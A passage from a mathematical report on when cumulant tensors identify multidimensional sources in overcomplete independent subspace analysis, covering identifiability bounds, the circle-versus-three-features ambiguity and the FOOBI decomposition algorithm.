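For planes in ten dimensions, $715/21 - 21$ is about 13.05, so the guarantee covers 12 planes. Together they have 24 dimensions, more than twice the number of measurements. The guarantee also holds for generic real mixtures, as it does for scalar sources. The next table gives the guarantee and the upper limit from counting.

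| Dimensions per subspace | Guaranteed, $n=10$ | Upper limit, $n=10$ | Guaranteed, $n=768$ | Upper limit, $n=768$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 12 | 34 | 9,503,362 | 9,504,900 |
| 3 | none | 19 | 6,321,945 | 6,324,256 |
| 5 | none | 7 | 3,756,482 | 3,760,368 |

The gap between the two numbers is always about $N$, which is negligible for 768 measurements but larger than the guaranteed number for ten. For planes, the theorems become useful at nine measurements, where they guarantee six planes. At $n = 768$, the guarantee covers subspaces of up to 37 dimensions, and the tensor determines at least 4,910 subspaces of that dimension. At 38 dimensions the bound no longer guarantees anything, because a single quartic in 38 variables has more than 100,000 coefficients.

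The gap probably comes more from the method of proof than from any real ambiguity. For scalar sources and ten measurements, the same two theorems guarantee 60 directions, while the sharp theorem gives 71. Carlini knew of no case in four variables where the count for planes is wrong, and had proved that it gives the right number of blocks for a generic polynomial up to degree five.

A computer calculation could narrow the gap. For ten measurements, one would choose 34 random planes with a random quartic on each, then compute the 21 vectors that span each tangent space. Yang notes that a single example of full dimension is enough, so if the resulting 714 vectors are linearly independent, 34 generic blocks are nondefective. Massarenti and Mella's theorem would then guarantee identifiability for 33 planes instead of 12.

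The same calculation can check a particular decomposition, generic or not. If the tangent spaces of its blocks are independent, no continuous family of alternatives passes through it, although a separate, distant alternative could still exist.

A sixth-order tensor determines more subspaces than a fourth-order one. Its blocks are polynomials of degree six, and the tangent-space check works as before. For ten measurements, the guarantee rises to 193 planes or 52 three-dimensional subspaces, whereas the fourth-order guarantee covered no three-dimensional subspaces. A condition tensor allows 36 planes at $n = 10$ but needs at least 36 covariance matrices. A cumulant tensor needs only one condition, though it requires non-Gaussian sources.

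### Why third order fails for planes

The third-order cumulant tensor has fewer entries and is easier to estimate, so one might hope to use it for skewed sources. For planes it usually does not work. The third cumulant of a two-dimensional source is a cubic in two variables, and a generic cubic of this kind is a sum of two cubes. Two planar sources therefore give

$$f = \ell_1^3 + \ell_2^3 + \ell_3^3 + \ell_4^3 .$$

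The first two cubes may come from one source and the last two from the other, but pairing $\ell_1$ with $\ell_3$ and $\ell_2$ with $\ell_4$ fits equally well, as does the third possible pairing. The tensor doesn't determine which pairing is correct. Ten planes in ten dimensions give 20 directions, which the tensor determines because the generic limit at order three is 21, but these directions can be paired in 654,729,075 ways.

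Massarenti and Mella prove a general version of this. If each member of a class is a generic sum of $r \ge 2$ simpler terms of one kind, a sum of two or more members never has a unique decomposition, because the simpler terms can be redistributed among the members. The tangent-space check also fails, because the three second derivatives of a cubic in two variables are linear polynomials in a two-dimensional space, so they are always dependent.

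Over the real numbers there is an exception. A source equally likely to be at any of the three corners of an equilateral triangle, centred at the origin with corners at distance one, has the third cumulant

$$\tfrac14\left(u_1^3 - 3u_1u_2^2\right) = \tfrac18\left[(u_1 + iu_2)^3 + (u_1 - iu_2)^3\right].$$

When a source's cubic has three distinct real roots, its two cubes are complex conjugates. Any real plane that contains one of these complex directions also contains its conjugate, so the pairing is fixed. If the cubic has only one real root, both cubes are real, and two or more sources of this kind can exchange directions.

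Third-order tensors also work for larger subspaces. A generic cubic in three variables is a sum of four cubes but not of three, and it does not split into separate variables. It passes the tangent-space check by the theorem on derivatives. The two theorems then guarantee 30,575 three-dimensional subspaces for 768 measurements, although they guarantee none for ten measurements.

At order four, planes avoid the pairing problem for a similar reason. Writing a generic quartic in two variables as a sum of fourth powers of linear forms takes at least three terms, and there are infinitely many ways to do it with three. The quartic therefore determines the plane that contains the directions but not the individual directions.

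### Rotation-symmetric sources

A point on a circle belongs to a class that the generic guarantee does not cover. Suppose that, in a suitable basis, rotating source $r$ does not change its distribution. Then the distribution of $u^{\mathsf T}s_r$ depends only on the length of $u$, and

$$\kappa_4(u^{\mathsf T}s_r) = \lambda_r\,(u_1^2 + \dots + u_L^2)^2 ,$$

where $\lambda_r$ is the fourth cumulant of a single coordinate. In the measurements, the block becomes $\lambda_r\,q_r(t)^2$ with $q_r(t) = t^{\mathsf T}A_rA_r^{\mathsf T}t$, the square of a quadratic of rank $L$. For a source uniformly distributed on a sphere, with coordinates of variance 1, $\lambda_r = -6/(L+2)$. This is $-1.5$ for a circle and only $-0.5$ for a sphere in ten dimensions, so these blocks become fainter as $L$ grows.

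Squares of quadratics in two variables form a three-dimensional subset of the five-dimensional space of quartics. A random quartic almost surely lies outside this subset, so the guarantee of 12 planes does not extend to circular sources.

Sums of squares have an obvious ambiguity. Taveira Blomenhofer, Casarotti and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability for mixtures of centered Gaussians and sums of powers of quadratics*, point out the identity

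$$q_1^2 + q_2^2 = \tfrac12(q_1+q_2)^2 + \tfrac12(q_1-q_2)^2 .$$

More generally, any orthogonal transformation of $q_1, \dots, q_R$ leaves the sum of their squares unchanged. This is the same freedom that made covariance insufficient for ICA. Ottaviani and Teixeira Turatti (2024), in *Generalized identifiability of sums of squares*, show that for generic quadratics it is often the only freedom. For quartics in four or more variables, the decomposition is unique up to an orthogonal transformation if there are no more squares than variables. But a generic quadratic has full rank, so it corresponds to a source that fills the entire measurement space. A fourth-order tensor cannot separate two or more such sources if they are rotation-symmetric.

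Requiring the blocks to have low rank removes the rotational ambiguity. For example, two circular sources in separate planes of a four-dimensional space give $q_1 = t_1^2 + t_2^2$ and $q_2 = t_3^2 + t_4^2$, which both have rank two. Any combination of them with both coefficients nonzero, such as $q_1 + q_2$ or $q_1 - q_2$, has rank four. The rotated decomposition is still algebraically valid, but its blocks no longer describe planes.

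When the planes overlap, the symmetric count from the previous section still rules out rotations for up to 36 generic planes in ten dimensions, because the span of their quadratics contains no other rank-two quadratics. With more than 36 planes, the span contains others, but a rotation would have to produce $R$ of them at once.

Excluding rotations is not enough for uniqueness, since another decomposition could use quadratics outside the span. We can instead apply the two general theorems to the class of squares of quadratics of rank at most $L$, which meets the same requirements as before. Each block has $nL - L(L-1)/2$ parameters, the same number as a covariance matrix of rank $L$. For planes in ten dimensions, this is 19.

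Changing $q$ by a small amount $\delta$ changes $q^2$ by about $2q\delta$. If $q = y_1^2 + \dots + y_L^2$, the changes that keep the rank at $L$ are sums of products of a $y_i$ and a linear polynomial. Every element of the tangent space at $q^2$ is therefore divisible by $q$. For $L \ge 2$, the greatest common factor of these elements is $q$ itself, up to a constant, because they include both $q y_1^2$ and $q y_2^2$. For $L = 2$, $q$ also factors over the complex numbers into two linear polynomials $\ell_1\ell_2$, so the block is $\ell_1^2\ell_2^2$. *Waring-like decompositions of polynomials* (2015) gives the tangent space of such products in two variables, which agrees with the one here.

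Since $715/19 - 19$ is about 18.6, the guarantee is 17 circular planes for ten measurements, and the count rules out more than 37. Both numbers are higher than for general planes because each block has fewer parameters. The guarantee is weaker in one respect, since it establishes uniqueness only among decompositions made entirely of squares. It does not rule out another decomposition with 17 planes whose quartics are not squares, so one has to know or assume that the sources are rotation-symmetric.

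At order six the rotation problem disappears even for full rank, because a rotation-symmetric source contributes a multiple of $q_r^3$ and orthogonal transformations do not preserve sums of cubes. Taveira Blomenhofer and colleagues prove, partly by computer, that a generic sum of up to $\binom{n}{2} + 1$ cubes of quadratics has a unique decomposition for $n \le 16$, apart from cube roots of unity. With ten measurements, the sixth-order cumulant can therefore separate 46 sources that each fill all ten dimensions, provided that they are rotation-symmetric in different bases. There are then no subspaces to find, and the tensor determines the shape of each source's covariance. The paper applies the theorem to a different model, in which each observation comes from one of several Gaussians with mean zero, but the polynomials have the same form.

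### Using the full distribution

All these limits arise because one tensor has finitely many entries. There is no limit on the number of non-Gaussian sources whose directions can be recovered from the full distribution, and the proof extends partly to subspaces. Ghurye and Olkin took a first step in 1962 by extending the Darmois–Skitovich theorem to random vectors with invertible matrices as coefficients. Theis's theorem settles the case where the whole mixing matrix is invertible. The derivation below covers overcomplete mixtures and uses the same method of repeated differences as for scalar sources.

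Let $U_r$ be the subspace of source $r$. Suppose that $U_1$ meets each of the other $U_r$ only at the origin, and that a second model with subspaces $W_1, \dots, W_K$ gives the same distribution. As in the scalar proof, we equate the two second characteristic functions and remove the term for $W_k$ by shifting $u$ perpendicular to $W_k$. If $U_1$ and $W_k$ share only the origin, these shifts still move $A_1^{\mathsf T}u$ in every direction. If $U_1$ meets every $W_k$ only at the origin, removing all terms except the one for $s_1$ leaves a repeated difference of $\psi_{s_1}$ that vanishes for all small shifts. Then $\psi_{s_1}$ is a polynomial and $s_1$ is Gaussian. Therefore, if $s_1$ is non-Gaussian, at least one $W_k$ must share at least a line with $U_1$.

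For scalar sources, sharing a line means having the same direction, and the proof is complete. Two planes, however, can share a line without being equal. Suppose that no $W_k$ equals the plane $U_1$, that the $W_k$ have at most two dimensions each, and that they meet one another only at the origin. The remaining shifts for a plane that shares a line with $U_1$ move $A_1^{\mathsf T}u$ in only one direction. Solving the resulting equation gives

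$$\psi_{s_1}(v) = \sum_k \varphi_k(b_k^{\mathsf T}v) + \text{a polynomial},$$

where the vectors $b_k$ point along the shared lines. The full distribution therefore determines the plane of every source whose second characteristic function does not have this form, however many planes there are.

Circular sources pass this test. The terms of degree $2k$ in $\psi_{s_1}$ are a multiple of $(v_1^2+v_2^2)^k$, and this multiple is nonzero for infinitely many $k$ because the source is not Gaussian. Since $(v_1^2+v_2^2)^k$ is never a combination of $k$ or fewer $2k$-th powers of linear polynomials, no fixed number of functions $\varphi_k$ is enough. A thousand generic planes in four dimensions with circular sources are identifiable from the full distribution, although their fourth-order tensor has only 35 distinct entries.

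A source that fails the test is $s_1 = (e_1 + e_3,\; e_2 + e_3)$, where $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ are independent and non-Gaussian. It is irreducible, because by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem no change of basis makes its two coordinates independent. But it is also a sum of three scalar sources along three lines in a plane. If a second source has the same structure in another plane, pairing each line in the first plane with one in the second gives three new planes that produce the same distribution. For generic lines, any such alternative needs more planes than the original two, because each original plane contains three lines and a new plane can contain at most two. The full distribution then determines the lines, and one can recover the original planes by finding the smallest set of planes that contains them all.

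## Deciding which directions belong together

Every limit so far assumes that we know how many dimensions each source has. In practice, we don't know in advance whether a recovered direction is a separate source or part of a higher-dimensional one. When the mixing is invertible, the distribution of the measurements determines which it is. In an overcomplete mixture it may not, and a point moving on a circle can have the same fourth-order tensor as three separate features in the same plane.

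### When the grouping is unique

When the mixing is invertible and the measurements have finite covariance, the split into irreducible parts is unique apart from order and choice of basis, with all the Gaussian components counted as one part. Theis stated this result with a short proof sketch. *Independent Subspace Analysis Is Unique, Given Irreducibility* (Gutch and Theis, 2007) gave a fuller sketch, and the journal version is *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces* (Gutch and Theis, 2012). The distribution determines the number of parts and the dimension of each, so the theorem does not require fixing the group sizes in advance.

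Irreducibility is necessary because merging independent groups of sources produces groups that are still independent of each other. Four independent scalar sources can also be treated as one group of four or as two pairs, and there are three ways to choose the pairs. Earlier theorems removed some of this freedom by assuming that all groups have the same size $k$. Theis objects that most random vectors are not mixtures of groups of size $k$. For these vectors, an algorithm will still return groups that are as independent as it can make them, but the groups will depend on the algorithm.

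Theis illustrates the problem with a mixture of a two-dimensional and a one-dimensional irreducible source. In 100 runs each, three standard ICA algorithms (FastICA, JADE and Extended Infomax) never recovered the original mixing matrix. JADE and Extended Infomax found the correct plane and line, but the two directions they returned inside the plane were not individually meaningful.

### Why the theorem holds

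Theis reduces the theorem to the claim that any irreducible independent part of the measurements must be one of the parts in a given split. A calculation with second derivatives is shorter and shows what each assumption does.

Let $s = (s_1, s_2, \dots)$ and $z = (z_1, z_2, \dots)$ be two splits of the same measurements into irreducible parts, none of them Gaussian. Choose the basis inside each part so that both vectors have the identity as covariance. Then $z = Ms$ with $M$ orthogonal. Write $M_{ai}$ for the block of $M$ that carries $s_i$ into $z_a$, and $H_i(v)$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the second characteristic function $\psi_{s_i}$. Because $z_a$ and $z_b$ are independent, the mixed second derivatives of $\psi_z$ between them are zero:

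$$\sum_i M_{ai}\,H_i(v_i)\,M_{bi}^{\mathsf T} = 0 \qquad (a \ne b).$$

Since $M$ is invertible, we can vary each $v_i$ while holding the others fixed. Each term in the sum must therefore be constant, which gives

$$M_{ai}\,D_i(v)\,M_{bi}^{\mathsf T} = 0, \qquad D_i(v) = H_i(v) - H_i(0).$$

Now fix one source $i$ and let $P_a = M_{ai}^{\mathsf T}M_{ai}$. The columns of $M$ are orthonormal, so the matrices $P_a$ add up to the identity. The last equation implies $P_aD_iP_b = 0$ for $a \ne b$, and therefore

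$$P_aD_i = P_aD_i\sum_b P_b = P_aD_iP_a = D_iP_a .$$

So $P_a$ commutes with $D_i(v)$ for every $v$. If $P_a$ had two different eigenvalues, every $D_i(v)$ would map each of the two eigenspaces to itself. The function $\psi_{s_i}$ would then be a sum of two functions of separate variables, and $s_i$ would be reducible. Hence $P_a = c_aI$ for some scalar $c_a$, and the $c_a$ sum to one.

If two of these numbers were nonzero, the equation $c_ac_bD_i = 0$ would make $H_i$ constant and $s_i$ Gaussian. So $s_i$ appears in exactly one $z_a$. Exchanging the roles of $s$ and $z$ shows that this $z_a$ contains no other source.

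Finite covariance ensures that the second derivatives exist, and invertible mixing lets the $v_i$ vary separately. Theis handles Gaussian sources by first splitting off the whole Gaussian part, which an earlier uniqueness theorem allows.

The calculation proves the factorisation of the characteristic function only near zero, because $\psi$ may not exist elsewhere. This is not enough in general, since two different distributions can have characteristic functions that agree near zero, as Forré (2026) explains in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*. For bounded sources, the factorisation extends everywhere because their characteristic functions are analytic. A general proof has to work with the characteristic function instead of its logarithm.

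### Zero patterns in one cumulant tensor

If two groups of coordinates are independent, every cumulant with indices from both groups is zero. In *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis*, Garrote-López and Stephenson (2024) study how much of the grouping these zeros can determine using cumulants of a single order. Whitening leaves only a rotation unknown, so the answer depends on which rotations preserve the zeros.

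They prove that, for a generic tensor of order three or more with this pattern, the only such rotations are those inside the groups and exchanges of equal-sized groups. The theorem covers only rotations in which every block is either zero or of full rank, which excludes, for example, a rotation that exchanges one direction from each of two planes.

They also show that such a rotation can preserve the zeros when the tensor is not generic. In their example, the third-order polynomial of one pair of coordinates is a combination of $(u_1+u_2)^3$ and $(u_1-u_2)^3$, and that of the other pair has the same form in $u_3$ and $u_4$. The two linear forms in each pair are perpendicular, so at order three each pair looks like two independent scalar sources. A rotation that exchanges $u_1+u_2$ with $u_3+u_4$ mixes the two pairs but keeps all the zeros. The conditions they list are correct for the coefficients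 of the polynomial, but not for the entries of the tensor.

By the second-derivative argument, this kind of reducibility is the only obstacle. The same proof works if we replace $\psi$ with the polynomial of a single cumulant tensor. The covariance and one cumulant tensor therefore determine the groups if every group's polynomial is nonzero and none is a sum of two polynomials, one possibly zero, in perpendicular sets of variables. We then no longer need the condition about full-rank blocks.

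For planes, the covariance determines which directions belong together even at order three, where the pairing is usually ambiguous in an overcomplete mixture. After whitening, cubes from different planes are always perpendicular, while two cubes from the same plane generally are not.

The zeros at one order do not prove independence. A point that is uniformly distributed on a circle half of the time and zero otherwise has dependent coordinates, yet its fourth-order cumulant tensor is exactly zero. Ribot and colleagues correctly state that scalar coordinates are independent if the off-diagonal cumulants vanish at every order and the cumulant generating function is finite near zero.

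### Preferred axes inside a group

Some groups of dependent coordinates have natural axes. Ribot and colleagues study coordinates that are pairwise mean independent, meaning that knowing one does not change the expected value of another. An example is a group of independent variables multiplied by random scales that may depend on one another. *Non-Independent Components Analysis* (2022) had already obtained identification results for sources with a common random variance.

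Pairwise mean independence makes every cumulant with indices $(i,j,\dots,j)$ zero for $i \neq j$. Ribot and colleagues prove that, for an invertible mixture, this pattern generically determines the axes. Pairwise mean independence is also the weakest such condition, because dropping it for a single pair makes the axes generically non-identifiable from any one cumulant tensor.

At order four, the axes are unique only if the coordinates' fourth cumulants are all different. This condition fails for a point on a circle, where every axis has the same fourth cumulant, and for a point uniformly distributed in a square. The square's coordinates are independent along its sides, but they are also pairwise mean independent along its diagonals. ICA therefore finds the sides, while the weaker criterion of pairwise mean independence allows both sets of axes.

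### Dependence and shared strength

Cumulants group statistically dependent coordinates, while a condition tensor groups coordinates with proportional profiles. The two groupings can differ even when both methods work perfectly.

Suppose a random point lies on a circle in one condition, and its first coordinate is doubled in another. The coordinates are dependent in both conditions, so cumulants group them into a plane. But the variance of the first coordinate quadruples while the variance of the second stays the same, so the condition tensor contains two separate lines with different profiles.

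The opposite happens when independent sources share a profile, as in the earlier example of two planes. If two independent Gaussian sources both have variance 1 in half of the observations and 9 in the other half, the condition tensor determines only the plane that contains them.

Pooling the two halves also makes these sources dependent. The average of $s_1^2s_2^2$ in the pooled data is $(1+81)/2 = 41$, whereas independent sources with the same variances would give $5 \times 5 = 25$. The fourth cumulant of the pooled data is $48|u|^4$, which is symmetric under rotation. A cumulant analysis therefore finds a plane even though the sources are independent within each condition, so anyone who reports a group should say which data they pooled.

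Harmeling, Meinecke and Müller, in *Analysing ICA Components by Injecting Noise*, compared groupings on a mixture of seven known signals: speech, music, a sine, a cosine, uniform noise and two Gaussian noises. A method based on non-Gaussianity found five groups: the sine with the cosine, the two Gaussian noises together, and each of the other three signals alone. A method based on correlations over time could not distinguish uniform from Gaussian noise, so it put all three noises in one group. A method based on changes in signal strength found even less structure.

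Second-order statistics shared between datasets can also determine the groups. In *Joint Independent Subspace Analysis*, Lahat and Jutten consider several datasets, each a mixture of Gaussian sources that is not identifiable on its own. The groups become identifiable when the correlation matrices within and between the datasets have a unique joint block-diagonal form.

### Irreducible sources in overcomplete mixtures

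The proof of the uniqueness theorem fails when the sources have more dimensions in total than there are measurements, because the arguments $v_i$ can no longer vary separately. In that case, the earlier argument by repeated differences still determines the direction of every non-Gaussian scalar source, but for planes it gives only the partial result in the previous section.

Overlapping planes can make the grouping ambiguous even when the planes are known. Suppose two planes share a line, and each plane is spanned by its own source. An additional scalar source along the shared line could be part of either planar source or a separate third source. All three descriptions give the same measurements.

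Irreducibility also has a weaker meaning in overcomplete mixtures, because an irreducible source may still be a sum of simpler ones. As in the example at the end of the previous section, three independent non-Gaussian scalar sources along different lines in a plane form one irreducible two-dimensional source. A point on a circle is also an irreducible two-dimensional source, so irreducibility doesn't distinguish the two cases, though most people would want to know which one they had found.

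### One circle or three features

Consider a source that is uniformly distributed on the unit circle with probability $p = 0.1$ and zero otherwise. Each coordinate has variance $0.1 \times \tfrac12 = 0.05$, so the covariance is $0.05\,I$. For a unit vector $u$, the fourth moment of $u^{\mathsf T}s$ is $0.1 \times \tfrac38 = 0.0375$. Subtracting $3 \times 0.05^2$ gives a fourth cumulant of $0.03$, and in general

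$$\kappa_4(u^{\mathsf T}s) = 0.03\,|u|^4 .$$

Now take three independent symmetric scalar sources along lines 60 degrees apart, with unit vectors $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$. For these lines,

$$\sum_{j=1}^3 (a_j^{\mathsf T}u)^2 = \tfrac32|u|^2, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^3 (a_j^{\mathsf T}u)^4 = \tfrac98|u|^4 .$$

The three sources match the circle's covariance if each has variance $1/30$, and they match its fourth-order cumulant if each has fourth cumulant $2/75$. Each source then has an excess kurtosis (the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance) of 24. A source that is zero with probability $26/27$ and otherwise $\pm\sqrt{0.9}$ with equal probability meets both conditions.

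The third and fifth cumulants are zero in both models, so the models agree at every order up to five. Rotating the three lines together does not change these cumulants. The fourth-order tensor determines the plane, because $|u|^4$ depends on both coordinates, but it does not determine whether the model has lines in that plane or which lines they are.

The ambiguity does not depend on the equal spacing. As earlier sections showed, a fourth-order tensor never determines three lines in one plane, and some irreducible source with no preferred lines can always produce the same polynomial.

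Two features in a plane are easier to recognise. To check for them, write the polynomial as

$$c_0u_1^4 + 4c_1u_1^3u_2 + 6c_2u_1^2u_2^2 + 4c_3u_1u_2^3 + c_4u_2^4$$

and form the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} c_0&c_1&c_2\\ c_1&c_2&c_3\\ c_2&c_3&c_4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each fourth power contributes a matrix of rank one, so two independent scalar sources give a matrix of rank at most two. The circle has $c_0 = c_4 = 0.03$, $c_2 = 0.01$ and the other two coefficients zero, and its matrix has rank three. The four-point source from the beginning of the report is reducible, and the test correctly gives rank two for it.

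If ten measurements contain 17 circular planes, a fourth-order CPD can describe them with 51 lines, three in each plane. This is well below the generic limit of 71, but that limit does not apply because the lines in each set of three are coplanar. The problem therefore can't be detected by comparing the number of directions with the limit.

### What order six adds

The sixth-order cumulant distinguishes the circle from the three lines. For a symmetric variable it is

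$$\kappa_6 = \mathbb E[s^6] - 15\,\mathbb E[s^4]\,\mathbb E[s^2] + 30\,\mathbb E[s^2]^3 .$$

Projecting the circle onto any unit vector gives a sixth moment of $0.1 \times \tfrac{5}{16} = 0.03125$ and a sixth cumulant of $0.006875$, the same in every direction. For the three lines, let $\theta$ be the angle between $u$ and one of them. Then

$$\sum_{j=1}^3 (a_j^{\mathsf T}u)^6 = \frac{15}{16} + \frac{3}{32}\cos 6\theta .$$

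The sixth cumulant is now larger along the lines than between them, in the ratio 11 to 9. It could be the same in every direction only if each source's sixth cumulant were zero, but then the total would also be zero, and the circle's sixth cumulant is not.

The average size of the sixth cumulant is an even clearer sign than its variation. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, every random variable satisfies

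$$\mathbb E[s^4]^2 \le \mathbb E[s^2]\,\mathbb E[s^6].$$

The three sources each have second moment $1/30$ and fourth moment $0.03$, so their sixth moments are at least $0.027$ and their sixth cumulants at least $0.0131$. Any projection of the three-line mixture therefore has a sixth cumulant of at least $0.0111$, compared with $0.0069$ for the circle.

Four lines 45 degrees apart can match the sixth-order tensor, because the sixth powers of the projections of $u$ onto them add up to exactly $\tfrac54|u|^6$. To match the circle at orders two, four and six, four equal sources would each need cumulants of $0.025$, $0.02$ and $0.0055$, which give a fourth moment of $0.0219$ and a sixth moment of $0.0132$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the fourth moment can't exceed the product of the second and sixth moments. Here the square is $0.00048$ and the product is only $0.00033$, so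 no such sources exist.

Unequal variances do not fix the violation. We can make one perpendicular pair of sources stronger and the other weaker without changing the covariance, but the weaker sources then violate the inequality even more.

The four lines give a valid decomposition of the sixth-order tensor when it is considered alone. Ruling them out requires comparing cumulants of different orders and checking whether real random variables could have those cumulants.

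Adding more sparse features does not help either. Suppose any number of independent symmetric sources, with unit vectors as directions and non-negative fourth cumulants, match the circle through order six. Averaging over all directions of $u$ shows that their second, fourth and sixth cumulants must add up to $0.1$, $0.08$ and $0.022$. In terms of cumulants, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for each source is

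$$\kappa_6 \ge \frac{\kappa_4^2}{\kappa_2} - 9\kappa_2\kappa_4 - 6\kappa_2^3 .$$

No source can have a variance above $0.05$, because that is the total variance in any direction. Adding the inequalities therefore shows that the sixth cumulants sum to at least $0.064 - 0.036 - 0.0015 = 0.0265$, which is more than $0.022$. So the covariance and the cumulants of orders four and six are enough to rule out every explanation of this kind.

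The cumulant order needed depends on the sources. In the model of Xiao and colleagues, the sixth cumulant of the sources is zero, so with three equally spaced columns the lowest-order cumulant that depends on the rotation is the eighth. Higher-order cumulants take more data to estimate, as a later section describes.

### Testing a proposed grouping

In practice, it is best to fit both one-dimensional components (lines) and multidimensional ones (blocks). Lahat's *Second Order Multidimensional Independent Component Analysis* proves that fitting lines and then clustering them is suboptimal in mean squared error, compared with optimal separation into blocks. Fitting lines is still a useful check, because they often fall inside the right subspaces.

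Theis gives a partial explanation. Many ICA algorithms look for a basis that makes several matrices as diagonal as possible. If the matrices have a common block-diagonal form, choosing the best axes inside each block gives a local optimum of this criterion. The remaining off-diagonal entries then show which directions belong to the same block.

This check needs a threshold when the matrices are estimated. Theis tested it on 10,000 samples from a ten-dimensional mixture with groups of sizes 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3. The method found sizes 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so it split one of the groups of size 2 into two groups of size 1. Theis reports that the result was quite sensitive to the threshold.

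The next step is to repeat the fit and check whether it finds the same lines. With an exact fourth-order tensor of a circle, different starting points lead to different sets of three lines in the same plane. With a finite sample, random errors may make one set fit better than the others, and every restart may then find the same meaningless lines. Fitting separate halves of the data avoids this problem. If two fits give different lines that span the same plane, only the plane is well determined.

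In *Estimating the Reliability of ICA Projections*, Meinecke, Ziehe and colleagues measure stability with the bootstrap, which draws new datasets from the observed data with replacement. They run ICA again on each new dataset and record how far the solution has rotated in the plane of each pair of components. A large variance for a pair means the data do not separate those two components well.

Harmeling and colleagues instead add Gaussian noise to the estimated sources, mix them again and repeat the separation. They then build a grouping matrix with large entries for pairs of sources that tend to end up in the same new component. In the experiment with seven signals, the sine and the cosine, which together describe a point moving on a circle, were unreliable individually but formed a separate block.

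Both methods were designed for mixtures that are not overcomplete. In an overcomplete mixture, one can match the lines and planes from different fits and measure the angles between them directly.

Unstable lines do not prove that the source is a circle, because two Gaussian sources, small samples and, at order four, three real features in a plane also produce them. A different statistic may remove the instability. When Meinecke and colleagues separated a mixture of two audio signals, two channels of Gaussian noise and one of uniform noise, the errors for the audio signals were about 0.15 with fourth-order cumulants and about 0.0001 with correlations over time.

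We can also test whether the coordinates inside a proposed group are dependent. If we can compute the coordinates, we can shuffle one of them across observations and compare averages, such as that of $s_1^2s_2^2$, before and after. For the circle with $p = 0.1$, shuffling reduces this average from $0.0125$ to $0.0025$. The test must use the basis in which the coordinates are closest to independent, because a reducible source can look dependent in any other basis. We can find this basis by running ICA inside the group.

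In an overcomplete mixture, we can't compute the coordinates exactly, but for a plane we can apply the 3-by-3 matrix test to the fitted fourth-order polynomial. If the matrix clearly has rank three, we can rule out two independent features but not three, because the three in the example above give exactly the same polynomial as the circle.

We can distinguish these cases by estimating the sixth-order cumulant only within the plane from the fourth-order fit. This means estimating the seven coefficients of a sixth-order polynomial on the plane, instead of the 5,005 distinct entries of the full tensor for ten measurements. In the example, a value near $0.0069$ in every direction supports the circle, while larger values with six peaks around the circle support three features. If the estimate is too noisy to decide, the data support the plane but not any particular description of what is inside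 it.

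## Computing the decomposition

A tensor can determine its sources even when there is no practical way to find them. For ten measurements, the fourth-order cumulant tensor generically determines 71 directions, but the efficient algorithms with explicit limits can recover at most 55. For 768 measurements, the tensor determines 19 million directions, and these algorithms can recover fewer than 300,000. Hillar and Lim proved that decomposing a tensor is NP-hard in general, so some restriction is unavoidable.

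### From the tensor to a space of matrices

Most of these algorithms begin by arranging the fourth-order cumulants in an $n^2$-by-$n^2$ matrix $F$, with a row for each pair of indices $(i,j)$ and a column for each pair $(k,l)$. Writing $\mathrm{vec}(X)$ for the entries of a matrix $X$ stacked into one long vector, we have

$$F = \sum_{j=1}^R \lambda_j\, \mathrm{vec}(a_ja_j^{\mathsf T})\,\mathrm{vec}(a_ja_j^{\mathsf T})^{\mathsf T}.$$

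If the matrices $a_ja_j^{\mathsf T}$ are linearly independent, the rank of $F$ is the number of sources, $R$. Generic columns satisfy this condition up to $R = n(n+1)/2$, which is 55 for ten measurements. With an estimated tensor, the remaining eigenvalues of $F$ are small instead of zero, so one estimates $R$ by looking for a drop in the size of the eigenvalues.

The eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues span the same space $\mathcal A$ as the matrices $a_ja_j^{\mathsf T}$. To recover these matrices, we search $\mathcal A$ for rank-one matrices. We can't use the eigenvectors directly because they are orthogonal to one another, while the inner product of $a_ja_j^{\mathsf T}$ and $a_ka_k^{\mathsf T}$ is $(a_j^{\mathsf T}a_k)^2$, which cannot be zero for every pair when $R > n$. By the trisecant lemma, the only rank-one matrices in $\mathcal A$ are generically multiples of the $a_ja_j^{\mathsf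 T}$ as long as $R \le n(n-1)/2$, or 45 for ten measurements.

### FOOBI

The fourth-order-only blind identification algorithm (FOOBI) of De Lathauwer and colleagues turns this search into linear algebra. Suppose first that every $\lambda_j$ is positive. Reshape the $R$ eigenvectors into symmetric matrices and multiply each by the square root of its eigenvalue to get $H_1, \dots, H_R$. Then

$$\sqrt{\lambda_j}\; a_ja_j^{\mathsf T} = \sum_{s=1}^R q_{sj}H_s$$

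for some orthogonal matrix $Q$, and the task is to find $Q$.

FOOBI uses a test for rank one. For two symmetric matrices $X$ and $Y$, let

$$\Phi(X,Y)_{ijkl} = x_{ij}y_{kl} + y_{ij}x_{kl} - x_{il}y_{kj} - y_{il}x_{kj}.$$

The entries of $\Phi(X,X)$ are twice the 2-by-2 minors of $X$, so they all vanish exactly when $X$ has rank at most one. A combination $\sum_s w_sH_s$ therefore has rank at most one when

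$$\sum_{s,t} w_sw_t\,\Phi(H_s,H_t) = 0 .$$

These equations are quadratic in the weights $w_s$. FOOBI makes them linear by replacing each product $w_sw_t$ with an entry $m_{st}$ of an unknown symmetric matrix $M$.

Each column $q_j$ of $Q$ gives a solution $M = q_jq_j^{\mathsf T}$, and any linear combination of these solutions is also a solution. If there are no others, every solution has the form $QDQ^{\mathsf T}$ with $D$ diagonal, and its eigenvectors are the columns of $Q$. With estimated cumulants there are no exact solutions, so FOOBI takes the $R$ best approximate ones and diagonalizes them jointly. For each $j$, it then forms the matrix $\sum_s q_{sj}H_s$ and gets $a_j$ from its best rank-one approximation. If every $\lambda_j$ is negative, the same steps work on $-F$. If the signs are mixed, $Q$ is no longer orthogonal and the diagonalization needs a different algorithm.

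The replacement of products by free unknowns can introduce false solutions. There are none exactly when the $R(R-1)/2$ arrays $\Phi(a_ja_j^{\mathsf T}, a_ka_k^{\mathsf T})$ with $j<k$ are linearly independent. Each entry of such an array is a product of two 2-by-2 minors of the matrix $(a_j, a_k)$. Wang and Seigal use the same products to test a mixing matrix for identifiability. With $p = n(n-1)/2$ minors there are $p(p+1)/2$ products, but every set of four measurements imposes one linear identity on them. This leaves

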